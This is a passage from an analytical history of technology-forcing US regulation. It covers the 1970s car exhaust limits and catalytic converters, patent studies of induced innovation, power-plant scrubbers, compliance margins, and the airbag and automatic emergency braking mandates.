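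The judges answered that relaxing the standard late would hurt whichever company had done best, which they thought was Ford. If General Motors or Chrysler failed to meet the standard in 1974, the EPA would probably lower it to what the slowest company could meet, and Ford would have spent money on equipment that made its cars worse to drive than its rivals' cars. A company that expects this has a reason not to take the lead.

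The court also said that if the three biggest companies all missed the limits, the EPA could in theory shut down the industry, but "would undoubtedly never" use that power.

The judges sent the case back to Ruckelshaus instead of ordering a suspension, gave him 60 days, and suggested that he could combine a delay with temporary limits. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges should assess engineering forecasts. He would have required the EPA to let the companies challenge its methods before it decided.

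The court thought a limited option to delay the standards would make it easier to be strict afterwards, because Congress had made the 1976 date absolute. This turned out to be wrong, as Congress and the EPA postponed the hydrocarbon limit three more times.

### Catalysts for California first

Ruckelshaus held new hearings in March and granted the delay on April 11, 1973. His staff had redone the forecast at a 95% confidence level and concluded that General Motors could meet the original limits on at least 93% of its sales, Ford on 55%, American Motors and International Harvester on 26%, and Chrysler on none. That came to 66% of the industry's sales, which Ruckelshaus did not think was enough to satisfy demand.

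Ruckelshaus's main worry was mass production. The industry would have to make more than ten million converters in the first year, without first trying them on some models, as it usually did with new parts. Car makers had an interest in stressing this risk, but two of their suppliers, Walker Manufacturing and W.R. Grace, gave similar warnings even though a delay would cost them sales. Ruckelshaus gave weight to their evidence.

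He therefore set stricter temporary limits for California than for the rest of the country. The California limits would require catalysts on all new passenger cars sold there, about 10% of the national market, while most models sold elsewhere could comply without catalysts.

| Limits in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
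| National limits, 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Ford's proposal for California, 1975 | 1.2 | 17 | 2.0 |
| California's own proposal, 1975 | 0.9 | 17 | 1.5 |
| Final limits for California, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Final limits for other states, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Original limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

A single, intermediate national limit would have left most of the learning to the least capable companies. Those with the dirtiest engines would have needed catalysts on most of their cars, while the leaders might have needed none. With a strict limit in one state, every company had to build catalyst cars across its range, but none had to risk its entire output.

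Ruckelshaus also had to decide whether each applicant had acted in good faith, and Chrysler nearly failed. It had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford and General Motors, or about a third as much per dollar of sales. In September 1972 it chose honeycomb catalysts from Universal Oil Products, which it had never tried in a car, over Engelhard's, which had performed best in Chrysler's own tests. The saving was about $5 a car. Engelhard's representatives testified that Chrysler was punishing them for contradicting it at the 1972 hearings. Chrysler denied this. Ruckelshaus found Engelhard's version of a key meeting more probable but did not settle the dispute.

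Ruckelshaus let Chrysler pass "with serious reservations", although it had tried less than the other companies. His main reason was that a finding of bad faith could have forced Chrysler to close in 1975 and put its employees out of work. This was the only sanction available, and he considered it too severe to use.

### General Motors changes sides

Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years. General Motors officials disagreed, telling Congress that catalytic converters were ready for the 1975 models and would save enough fuel to cover their price of about $150.

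Catalysts saved fuel because they cleaned the exhaust after it left the engine, which let engineers tune the engine for efficiency again. Between 1968 and 1974, car makers had cut emissions mainly by changing the fuel mixture and spark timing. According to the National Academies, some of these changes made cars less economical and less pleasant to drive, which encouraged people to tamper with the emission controls.

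General Motors had more to gain from this than its rivals because its 1974 cars had the worst fuel economy of any American producer's. It had also invested about $215 million in converters, by one estimate that Dexter cites. *Business Week* reported that it planned to put them on some 1975 cars even if Congress froze the limits. As in Puller's model, a company that has already paid for a solution may want its rivals to have to pay for one too. The evidence does not show how much that motive mattered compared with the fuel savings.

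Congress kept the temporary limits in 1974, and catalysts spread through the new-car market almost at once. The National Academies give these shares of new cars and light trucks, rounded here to whole percentages:

| Model year | No catalyst | Oxidation catalyst | Three-way catalyst or fuel injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1975 | 17% | 81% | 2% |
| 1976 | 16% | 82% | 2% |
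| 1977 | 11% | 85% | 4% |
| 1978 | 8% | 88% | 4% |
| 1979 | 8% | 90% | 2% |
| 1980 | 0% | 94% | 5% |
| 1981 | 0% | 31% | 69% |

General Motors fitted catalysts to all its 1975 cars, including small cars that could have met the limits without them. Chrysler fitted them to 75% of its cars, Ford to 70% and American Motors to about a third.

No new car had a catalyst in 1974, and four out of five had one a year later. This is strong evidence against the claim that companies stick to existing practice under an enacted rule. But the cars on sale in 1975 met only the temporary limits, which allowed more than three times as much hydrocarbon as the original law. The enacted standard had therefore forced a new technology into use, even though the cars did not yet meet it.

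### The three-way catalyst

Nitrogen oxides were the harder problem. They form when air gets very hot inside the engine, but fuel also burns most completely at high temperatures. Engineers could cool the combustion by feeding some exhaust back into the cylinders or by delaying the spark, but at the tighter limits these methods increasingly hurt performance and fuel economy.

An oxidation catalyst does not help, because nitrogen oxides need to lose oxygen instead of gaining it. A three-way catalyst, which contains rhodium as well as platinum, handles all three pollutants by letting them react with each other. Carbon monoxide, for example, takes oxygen from nitric oxide:

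2CO + 2NO → 2CO₂ + N₂

The products are carbon dioxide and ordinary nitrogen. The exhaust must also contain just enough oxygen to burn the rest of the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, which happens when the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel by weight. With more air, the carbon monoxide reacts with the spare oxygen instead of with the nitrogen oxides, which then escape. If there is less air, some of the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons are left unburned.

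An ordinary carburettor could not hold the mixture that steady while a driver sped up and slowed down. Engineers solved this by putting an oxygen sensor in the exhaust pipe and connecting it to a small computer. The computer adds fuel when the sensor detects too much oxygen and cuts the fuel back when it detects too little.

Universal Oil Products had proposed a three-way converter in 1973, but a General Motors vice president still called the idea "a theoretical possibility" in early 1975. Volvo and Saab pursued it. According to Dexter, rising Swedish wages and a strong currency were hurting their American sales, and they hoped better technology would protect their position there. Both companies already used fuel injection from the German supplier Bosch, which also developed the sensor. Engelhard supplied the catalyst.

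In June 1976 California's Air Resources Board published results for four test Volvos. Adjusted for 50,000 miles of wear, the cars emitted an average of 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.17 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. All three figures were below the original 1970 limits, which American companies were still fighting as impossible. The cars also used less fuel than the dirtier Volvos sold in other states.

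A Ford engineer called the board's announcement "half a press release". Critics pointed out that California's test procedure was less strict than the EPA's, that the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, and that the system relied on fuel injection, which cost about $150 more than a carburettor. They also doubted that it would work on engines with more than four cylinders, or that mines could supply enough rhodium. Some of these problems were soon solved. Ford and General Motors put three-way systems with electronic carburettors on some 1978 cars in California, and by 1980 companies were selling six- and eight-cylinder cars with three-way systems.

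Volvo's nitrogen oxide figure was far below the 1.5 grams that California required for 1977. Volvo had good reasons to go beyond that limit, because federal law still scheduled a limit of 0.4 grams for 1978 and the new system saved fuel. The figure therefore doesn't show that companies exceed limits without an incentive, and it is not a clear counterexample to the weaker version of the cap claim, on which effort stops at whatever the law demands.

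### What the law did not achieve

The limits that Congress set in 1970 for the mid-1970s moved repeatedly, as the dates in Dexter show:

| Decision | Model year for 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons | Model year for 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, 1970 | 1975 | 1976 |
| EPA, 1973 | 1976 | 1977 |
| Congress, 1974 | 1977 | 1978 |
| EPA, 1975 | 1978 | 1978 |
| Congress, 1977 | 1980 | Replaced by 1.0 grams from 1981 |

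In 1975 Russell Train, by then head of the EPA, granted another year because he feared that converters would emit dangerous amounts of sulphates, a danger that never materialised. The 1977 amendments delayed the original carbon monoxide limit until the early 1980s. They also raised the nitrogen oxide limit from the 0.4 grams Congress had chosen in 1970 to 1.0 grams, which was still about 70% below the emissions of an uncontrolled car. According to Johnson, national rules did not go below 0.4 grams until the EPA and the car makers agreed in 1998 on 0.3 grams by 2001.

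Volvo's test cars had beaten the 0.4 limit a year before Congress dropped it. But one four-cylinder model did not prove that the whole industry could meet the limit by 1978, and even California's board had recommended waiting until 1981. The delays may have done little harm. But by 1977, a company that had always expected the next deadline to be postponed would have been right every time.

Uncertainty about the nitrogen oxide limit also affected which technologies companies backed. Chrysler had developed a "lean-burn" engine that used extra air and precise spark timing to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons without a catalyst. The engine alone could not meet the tighter nitrogen oxide limits, so its value depended on Congress relaxing them. When Congress failed to act in 1975, Chrysler cut its planned number of 1976 lean-burn vehicles from 200,000 to 65,000. Some observers suspected that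 it did so more because of regulation than because of technical trouble.

Oxidation converters added about $110 to the price of a 1975 car. General Motors' first three-way systems cost the company $165 to $185 a car, and it passed $100 of that on to buyers. These costs were small compared with the shutdown that Ford had warned of in 1970.

### How much credit California deserves

Ann Carlson, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in a 2026 Live Science article that histories give the 1970 law too much credit and California too little. In her account, the courts gave car makers an extra year, but California asked Ruckelshaus for permission to set limits that would require catalysts. He agreed, despite the car makers' claims that catalysts were neither effective nor available. Companies had to respond because California was the country's largest car market. Carlson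 concludes that the technology would have developed more slowly without the state's pressure.

Ruckelshaus's 1973 decision supports only part of this. Chrysler did oppose catalysts in California, but Ford and General Motors had proposed limits for the state that they said would require catalysts. Ruckelshaus rejected California's own proposal of 17 grams for carbon monoxide because it was too loose to guarantee catalysts, and imposed 9.0 instead. The federal deadline had already led the companies to prepare factories for all their 1975 cars. They would probably have introduced the oxidation catalyst at about the same time without California, although a trial in one state made it easier for Ruckelshaus to insist on a start in 1975.

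Carlson's argument is stronger for the three-way catalyst, which her article does not discuss separately. In 1975, while the EPA was postponing the national limits, California set 1977 limits of 0.41 grams for hydrocarbons, 9.0 for carbon monoxide and 1.5 for nitrogen oxides. Volvo, Saab, General Motors and Ford all sold their first three-way cars in California or the surrounding region. By the time the national limit of 1.0 grams for nitrogen oxides took effect in 1981, these companies had been making the system for three or four years, and General Motors had already decided to put it on every car it sold in the United States.

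## Car makers' inventive effort before and after the limits took hold

In 1975 car makers sold a technology that no new car had used a year earlier, but this does not show how much research the 1970 law caused, or whether companies kept inventing once they could meet the limits. Patents give a rough answer, because each one records when a company applied for it. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, counted US patents on car emission control from 1970 to 1998 and compared them with the strictness of the rules.

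### Counting patents

Lee and colleagues searched patent abstracts for combinations of seven words, including "catalysts", "exhausts" and "engine". They also searched the patent office's categories for catalytic converters, then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant patents, such as those for catalysts used in power plants. This left 2,098 successful applications by companies, or about 72 a year.

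The applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, began to fall in the middle of the decade, and stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s. They climbed again as California passed a new clean air law in 1988 and Congress tightened the national limits in 1990.

To test whether invention followed the strictness of the rules, Lee and colleagues needed a number for strictness. They chose official estimates of what emission-control equipment cost per car, which jump in 1975 with the oxidation catalyst and again in 1981 with the three-way catalyst. Their model has this general form:

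expected patents = exp(*a* + *b* × equipment cost a year earlier + other factors)

The general level of patenting, *a*, and its link with cost, *b*, can differ between periods. A positive *b* means that companies applied for more patents when the previous year's cost was higher. One of the other factors was the total number of car patents, included in case the whole industry had become more inventive, but it made no clear difference. The table gives *b* where it is statistically significant at the 5% level.

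| Period | Limits on cars | All companies | Fifteen leading companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–73 | Congress enacts the 90% cuts | 0.061 | 0.077 |
| 1974–77 | Temporary limits apply, full cuts delayed | No clear link | No clear link |
| 1978–81 | Delayed limits take effect | −0.009 | No clear link |
| 1982–85 | No change | No clear link | No clear link |
| 1986–89 | No change | No clear link | No clear link |
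| 1990–93 | Congress enacts new limits | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 1994–98 | New limits take effect | No clear link | No clear link |

The link is positive in the two periods when Congress had just enacted stricter limits and companies were preparing to meet them. Lee and colleagues conclude that technology-forcing standards stimulated invention, and that the figure for the early 1970s is larger because the 1970 law required more.

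The regression is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cost estimates barely change in the periods that matter most. Lee and colleagues assumed that costs were constant from 1970 to 1972 and from 1984 until 1994. The result for 1990–93 therefore shows only that companies were patenting more than before, not that they were responding to changes in cost during those years. The result for 1970–73 rests on at most one change in cost. The two results are therefore a poor guide to which law had more effect. The plain count of patents, with its two peaks and the long trough between them, is better evidence.

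The negative figure for 1978–81 also has more than one possible explanation. Lee and colleagues suggest that companies put less effort into invention after Congress postponed the limits in 1977. But they think the industry may also have developed the three-way catalyst by the mid-1970s. In that case, costs rose around 1981 because companies were fitting the device to their cars, while patents fell because they had already invented it. Patenting began to decline about two years before the 1977 vote, but the EPA and Congress had already granted other delays by then.

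### Who did the inventing

Car makers and their suppliers both patented more in the early 1970s and early 1990s. In a related study, *Forcing technological change*, Lee, Veloso and colleagues (2010) used patents, interviews and engineering papers to show that suppliers were an important source of invention in the 1970s and that car makers gradually took the lead.

The cap claim is about the companies that have to comply. A catalyst supplier doesn't have to meet the limit, and it earns more if its product works better than a rival's. An enacted limit can therefore create an incentive to invent outside the regulated industry, provided suppliers expect car makers to buy. California's suppliers had expected this in 1964 and were disappointed, but car makers did buy Engelhard's catalysts under the 1970 law.

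Lee and colleagues also asked whether the law gave American companies a lead over foreign ones. They found some evidence of this in 1970–73, but the link was weak once they accounted for foreign companies' patents, and it had disappeared by the 1990s. In the published version of the study, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (2011), they call the effect temporary.

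### What the peaks and the trough mean

The surge in patents after 1970 is evidence against the strong version of the cap claim, that effort stays at the level of existing practice. But the patent record starts in the year the law passed, so the surge can't be compared with earlier patenting. The second surge is harder to interpret because it began in the late 1980s, before Congress acted. Companies may have been responding partly to the threat of regulation and partly to California's new law.

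The limits on cars did not change between 1981 and 1994, and companies applied for few patents for most of that time. This fits the weak version, which says that companies' inventive effort goes no further than the rule requires. They never stopped applying completely, as one would expect if they were still looking for cheaper ways to comply.

Engineers in the 1980s probably still had plenty of room to improve on the first working three-way catalysts, but no new limit required them to. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2023), in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, assembled half a century of official test results for new American cars and light trucks. Emissions per mile of the three main pollutants fell by a further 75% to 95% between 1990 and 2018, even though the basic method was still to pass the exhaust over precious metals.

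Patents are also an imperfect measure of effort. Companies do not patent everything, including much of the work of fitting a converter to a particular engine, and a trivial patent counts as much as a major one. The antitrust settlement of 1969 may also have distorted the count, because it ended car makers' royalty-free sharing of patents and so made patents more valuable to them. Some of the early surge could therefore be companies patenting work they would previously have shared. This cannot be the whole explanation, because suppliers outside the agreement patented more too.

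Jacobsen and colleagues avoid these problems by measuring exhaust instead of inventions. California first limited carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons on 1966 models, and the federal government followed on 1968 models. Emissions of both pollutants fell in California in 1966 and in the rest of the country only in 1968. Nitrogen oxides, which neither government yet limited, rose slightly. From this and later comparisons, they estimate that the standards caused between 50% and 100% of the long decline in emissions. The early limits did not force new technology, since companies met them by adjusting engines, but the comparison shows that car makers would not have cleaned up exhaust that quickly on their own.

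### The same question in power plants

The car study lacks an earlier baseline, but one exists for sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants. London power stations had used scrubbers since 1926, and the US government had paid for research on controlling the gas since 1955. Yet *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) found that inventors filed no more than four relevant US patents a year until 1970. Congress then ordered national air quality standards and limits on new plants, and after that inventors filed at least 76 a year until the record ends in the mid-1990s.

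Taylor and colleagues found that new laws, together with one serious attempt at a law, accounted for 39% of the yearly variation in patent counts, while public research spending accounted for 4%. The 39% somewhat overstates how well the laws explain the counts, because the researchers chose the years in which inventors would probably be responding to each law. Still, fifteen years of publicly funded research without a binding limit had produced almost no patents.

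Stricter rules also changed what people invented. In the early 1970s, patents on cleaning coal before burning it grew quickly, because cleaned coal could help a plant comply. In 1979 the EPA required new plants to cut their potential emissions by 70% to 90%, but commercial coal cleaning removed less than 30% of the sulphur. Patents on coal cleaning collapsed, while work on better scrubbers continued.

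Patents peaked in 1978, 1979, 1988 and 1992. Three peaks came soon after Congress or the EPA had adopted new rules, but the 1988 peak followed a Senate bill that failed. Experts told Taylor and colleagues that inventors had expected that bill or a similar one to pass. This is good evidence that pending rules make companies act, which is half of the argument behind the cap claim. The other half is that the effort ends once rules are enacted, and the other three peaks contradict it.

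Taylor and colleagues concluded that a government could not rely on threats alone, a strategy they call "deliberate uncertainty". Companies would eventually stop believing the threats, and if the government then did regulate, its rules might not reward the work it had encouraged. During the 1980s, inventors worked on cheap "dry" scrubbers because they believed Congress would require them at existing plants. The law Congress passed in 1990 instead let plants trade permits to pollute. Most plants found it cheaper to switch to low-sulphur coal, and the market for dry scrubbers stopped growing.

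Taylor later studied American permit-trading programmes and concluded that they had not stimulated invention and may have slowed it, according to Legal Planet's *Pollution Markets Haven't Stimulated Innovation* (2012). Permits cost less than analysts had expected. Berkeley Lab, where Taylor worked, attributes the low prices partly to the unexpected range of methods that companies found for cutting emissions. The low prices reduced companies' costs but made further invention less valuable.

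Taylor and colleagues recommend enacted standards, rather than threats, that officials revisit about every five years and tighten as technology improves. Companies would then always expect a stricter rule, which could encourage them to hide progress to avoid it (the ratchet effect). This danger is probably smaller where independent suppliers do much of the inventing, since a scrubber maker gains from the stricter rule that a power company has to pay for.

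Work on scrubbers continued long after the first deadlines. The cost of building the main type halved over twenty years, and the cost of running one fell by about 17% each time the total electricity generated by plants using it doubled. A company that wants to comply more cheaply has good reason to do this work even if it never cuts pollution by more than the law requires. David Popp argues in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* that, before 1990, plant operators who had to install scrubbers wanted cheaper ones but had little incentive to seek ones that removed more pollution.

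Yet by 1989 the best scrubbers were removing 95% of the sulphur dioxide, when the strictest national rule required 90%. That could be a counterexample to the weak version of the cap claim, but scrubber makers may have had other reasons to exceed the rule. Bills for stricter limits kept coming before Congress in the 1980s, and American makers were also selling abroad, where Germany was rapidly fitting scrubbers to its plants.

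### How far below the limit new cars test

Cars seem to offer a much bigger counterexample, because most new models test far below the legal limit. EPA's *2005 Light Duty Certification Test Results* (2016) lists one Aston Martin sold in California as certified at 0.05 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, against a limit of 0.07, and 0.6 grams of carbon monoxide, against a limit of 4.2. Its compliance margin, the gap between the certified level and the limit as a share of the limit, was 29% for nitrogen oxides and 86% for carbon monoxide.

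Such margins are normal. According to EPA's *2007 Progress Report Vehicle and Engine Compliance Activities* (2008), they had historically been about 50%. Average margins for 2007 models ranged from 46% to 96%, depending on the pollutant and the category of limit. Margins also varied a good deal between companies. Among cars and light trucks certified to the most common set of limits that year, Ford's average margin for nitrogen oxides was 33% and BMW's was 78%.

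Most of this apparent voluntary effort beyond the law is probably a safety margin for complying with it. The limit applies for a car's whole useful life, which was 120,000 miles for these models, and the company has to predict at the start how its emission controls will age. Parts wear out or fail, and small variations between parts can add up. If emissions on the road might be twice the prediction, the company has to aim for half the limit.

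The EPA and the manufacturers test cars that are already on the road, and a model that exceeds the limit can face an expensive recall. Jacobsen and colleagues report that emissions recalls covered 80 million vehicles between 1975 and 2008, about 16% of all those sold, though some involved only minor matters. The EPA may also select a model for an extra test before it goes on sale if its certified emissions are very close to the limit, according to TransportPolicy.net's *US: Compliance and Enforcement*.

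Some companies had another reason to go lower. Under the rules in force in 2007, a manufacturer whose fleet beat the average limit for nitrogen oxides earned credits, which it could save for later years or sell to a competitor. Customers probably offered little reward. Jacobsen and colleagues found no evidence that buyers cared about, or even knew, their car's emissions of these pollutants.

Car makers mostly kept emissions a safe margin below the limit and cut them further only when the limit tightened. Emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons levelled off between 1984 and 1993, when the limits on cars did not change, and emissions levelled off again between 2007 and 2017. When the limits tightened, emissions fell. If companies had wanted cleaner cars for their own sake, they would have kept cutting emissions while the limits stayed the same, and their margins would have widened each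 year.

Even this test is imperfect, because a company may widen its margin when pollution control gets cheaper, to reduce the risk of a recall. Levelling off is also less direct evidence of motive than an explicit agreement to do no more than the law requires, like the one some European car makers later reached on diesel exhaust. But the exhaust tests and the patents both indicate that car makers developed new technology when an enacted limit required it, and did much less when the limit stayed the same.

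Nitrogen oxide emissions from new light trucks fell steadily from 1982 to 1987, although the federal limit hardly changed. This apparent exception still fits the pattern of emissions falling as limits tighten. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that California was gradually tightening its own limit for trucks in those years, and the national test records do not separate trucks built for California from the rest.

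## Airbags, automatic braking and drunk-driver detection

In July 1969 federal safety officials proposed requiring airbags, which were not yet on sale, in all new cars by January 1972. Catalytic converters reached most new American cars within five years of the 1970 exhaust law that led to them, but airbags did not become compulsory on every new car until the 1998 models. The agency responsible for the airbag rule, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has since taken on two similar mandates, for automatic emergency braking and for technology that stops drunk people from driving. In late 2026 car makers did not yet have to comply with either.

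### A deadline that kept moving

Around 1970, only about 20% to 30% of people in cars used lap belts, and at most 5% used a lap belt with a shoulder harness. Officials therefore wanted passive restraints, such as airbags, which work without any action by the occupant. When a sensor detects the sudden slowing of a crash, it triggers a burst of gas that fills the airbag. The bag cushions the person and then deflates, all within half a second.

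The rule, Standard 208, was formally a performance standard. It limited the forces on a test dummy when a car hit a wall at 30 mph, and let car makers choose how to meet those limits. They complained that only an airbag could pass. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit found nothing in the record to contradict them.

The deadline moved many times, both before and after that case:

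| Decision | When cars would need passive restraints |
|---|---|
| Proposal, July 1969 | January 1972 |
| Revised proposal, 1970 | January 1973 |
| Final rule, November 1970 | July 1973 for front seats, July 1974 for all seats |
| Amendment, March 1971 | August 1973 for front seats |
| Amendment, February 1972 | August 1975, with a seat-belt device allowed until then |
| Court ruling, December 1972 | No date until NHTSA specified a better dummy |
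| Transportation Secretary, 1977 | 1982 to 1984 models, largest cars first |
| NHTSA, October 1981 | Never (rule repealed) |
| Transportation Secretary, 1984 | 1987 to 1990 models, unless enough states required belt use |
| Congress, 1991 | 1998 models, and only airbags would do |

The early changes mostly gave car makers more time, often because they had asked for it. In April 1971 Ford's two top executives, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, complained to President Nixon about airbags at the White House. That October NHTSA proposed letting companies fit an ignition interlock instead of airbags. The interlock stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring it.

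### The power to force technology and the need for a test

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers asked the Sixth Circuit to overturn the airbag rule. They argued that the 1966 safety law let the agency require only devices that were ready to install. The judges disagreed, writing that this reading would prevent officials from requiring any improvement until manufacturers had made it voluntarily, the situation Congress had passed the law to end. The industry's trade association had asked Congress to tie safety standards to the manufacturers' own pace of innovation, and a House committee had refused.

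NHTSA could therefore set standards that required companies to spend more on safety technology than they otherwise would. It could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business. The judges added that if a device still needed work as the deadline approached, the agency should review the rule and decide whether to postpone, change or abandon it.

The car makers also won on the law's requirement that standards be stated in "objective terms". The court took this to mean that a test must give identical results under identical conditions, and that passing must depend on instrument readings rather than people's opinions. NHTSA's test dummy did not meet this requirement. Its specification allowed the neck to be very stiff or very floppy, which changed the forces on the head, and was similarly loose about the chest and skull. A car could pass with the manufacturer's dummy and fail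 with the government's, even though both dummies met the specification.

NHTSA had claimed only that the dummy was the best available, not that it was fully objective. It promised to write a better specification later and, until then, not to penalise a company if the agency concluded that differences between dummies had caused a failed test. The court called the assurance about penalties "illusory" because it left the result to officials' judgment. The government could require companies to invent a safety device, but not to invent the test for it at the same time. The judges told NHTSA to specify a better dummy, then allow a reasonable time before the rule took effect.

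Judge William Miller dissented from this part of the ruling. He thought "objective" meant only that a result could be measured, and he thought the agency could expect car makers to help develop the test along with the device. He warned that the decision would postpone airbags indefinitely.

Airbags were then delayed for many years, but the crash-test dummy caused little of that delay. NHTSA told Senator Warren Magnuson that the dummy had become its main focus after the ruling, and it published a tighter specification in August 1973, eight months after the ruling. The court's demand for a reliable test also protected the rule's supporters, because a company that fails an unreliable test can reasonably blame the test.

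### Repeal and rescue

In 1970 General Motors planned to make passive restraints standard on all its 1975 cars. After the deadline slipped, it offered airbags as an option instead. *Innovation and Technology Policy* (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007) reports that the company ordered 100,000 sensor systems but sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976. Sales were low even though airbag cars did not need the unpopular interlock. General Motors dropped the option and joined the rule's opponents.

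General Motors bore the cost of introducing airbags first, while the government kept excusing other carmakers from installing them. This differed from the case of catalysts, where a binding limit made its rivals buy similar equipment.

In June 1976 the Department of Transportation (1976) proposed extending the existing choice of restraints for another year. The next administration revived the mandate in 1977, but NHTSA repealed it in 1981 under President Reagan. The agency had expected airbags in about 60% of new cars, but car makers planned to use automatic seat belts in nearly all of them, and most of these belts would be easy to detach. The agency reasoned that the rule would save few lives if people detached the belts and left them that way.

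Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* that the repeal was arbitrary. If detachable belts did not work, NHTSA could have required airbags, but it had not considered doing so. The Court saw no reason to revoke an achievable standard just because the industry had chosen an ineffective way to meet it. NHTSA could still repeal the rule, but it would need a reasoned explanation, and the decision did not make it much harder for the agency to postpone the rule instead.

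In 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered passive restraints in 10% of model-year 1987 cars, rising to all cars by model year 1990. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the US population passed suitable seat-belt laws by April 1989. Car makers paid for a campaign to pass such laws, much as the theory of regulatory threats would predict. Many states passed seat-belt laws, but too few of the laws qualified to cancel the requirement.

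Chrysler made airbags standard in its American-built cars in 1988, and Ford began to install them in 1989. Lee and colleagues cite a history by John Graham, who mainly credits buyers' growing willingness to pay for safety. But by then companies had to fit some kind of passive restraint, so demand probably better explains why they chose airbags over automatic belts than why they fitted any restraint at all. Airbags were already on sale when Congress made them compulsory in 1991, so that law was technology-following.

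### What the unbelted dummy did to airbags

A passive restraint has to protect people who don't wear seat belts, so the dummy in the 30 mph crash test wore no belt. It was also the size of an average man. An unbelted man keeps moving forward when the car stops, and an airbag has only a few hundredths of a second to fill before he hits the dashboard or steering wheel. To pass the test, manufacturers fitted large bags that inflated with great force.

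That force could kill a child or a small driver sitting close to the bag, even in a minor crash they would otherwise have survived. NHTSA attributed about 290 deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008 to airbags. Most of the victims were unbelted or improperly restrained, many were children, and nearly 90% of the deaths were in vehicles built before 1998. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives from 1987 to 2017. The mandate therefore did far more good than harm, but a better test could have prevented many of the deaths airbags caused.

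Engineers had known about the danger since at least the early 1970s, when the airbag supplier Eaton said it expected to solve the problem of a bag going off near a child standing by the dashboard. In 1972 the car makers argued that the test dummy poorly predicted what would happen to a person. The Sixth Circuit did not rule on that argument because it had already found the dummy inadequate. The court's doctrine made NHTSA's test repeatable, but the test could still leave out the people most at risk.

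In 1997 NHTSA allowed a gentler test for unbelted dummies, which let companies reduce the force of their airbags. A 1998 law required the agency to improve protection for people of different sizes, belted and unbelted, while minimising the danger to children. NHTSA then issued a rule that made manufacturers design for people the original test had not covered, using dummies of several sizes, including small women and children. The rule also brought back the test in which a car carrying unbelted adult dummies crashes into a wall.

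### Why airbags took longer than catalysts

Gerard and Lave compared the two mandates and concluded that airbags took longer because of politics and the regulatory process, not because they were more complex or expensive. In Lee and colleagues' summary of the argument, car makers took the exhaust deadlines more seriously because the EPA needed Congress to postpone them, while NHTSA could postpone its own deadlines.

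The contrast was not absolute, because the EPA itself granted some delay. But the suspension clause made companies show that they had tried, whereas NHTSA could publish a new date after a round of comments, and each new administration could change its mind. The president and his appointees were also easier to lobby than two houses of Congress.

Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat technology as a "black box". Gerard and Lave assumed that car makers had suitable airbags by 1973 and suitable converters by 1975, but a device can go on sale before it is mature, especially when suppliers and car makers have to develop it together. Airbags later killed some children, which supports this objection. A 1973 deadline would probably have put even cruder airbags into millions of cars.

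Complexity is still a poor explanation for a delay of more than twenty years. General Motors was selling airbags in 1974, and carmakers took only a few years to convert whole model ranges in the late 1980s. The companies might have solved the remaining problems sooner if they had expected to sell airbags. Gerard and Lave's account fits the timing better, while Lee and colleagues help to explain why an early deadline would have been risky.

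Patents give some evidence that the stalled rule still encouraged research. Lee and colleagues counted 6,357 patents on car safety between 1968 and 1998. The numbers rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and rose again in the 1990s, much like those for exhaust controls. Companies patented more when required safety equipment had cost more the year before, and this was also true for airbags and seat belts alone. But the full count includes tyres, brakes and theft prevention, so its rise and fall is weak evidence about airbags.

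### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to spot an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not react in time. In 2016, twenty car makers promised to fit a basic version to nearly all new cars by September 2022. To qualify, a system needed only to slow the car somewhat in tests at no more than 25 mph. Some form of the technology is now in 90% of new cars, according to *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of safety groups and insurers.

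A voluntary promise had therefore spread technology that companies already had. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to make the braking systems compulsory, and the agency's rule of 2024 demanded far better performance. AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking* gives the main requirements for cars and light trucks from September 2029:

- The car must stop without touching a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph.
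- It must brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent.
- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for them at up to 45 mph.

NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car needs about six times as much road to stop from 62 mph as from 25 mph. The system must therefore detect hazards from much further away, where a stopped car is harder to tell from a harmless object. Braking for a harmless object may cause a rear-end collision.

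The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main car makers' trade group, told Congress in June 2024 that the 62 mph requirement was practically impossible with available technology. It pointed out that only one vehicle NHTSA tested had met the stopping requirements. But even one such vehicle weakens the claim of impossibility. It also makes the rule a borderline case of technology forcing, since one car could already do much of what the rule would require of every car.

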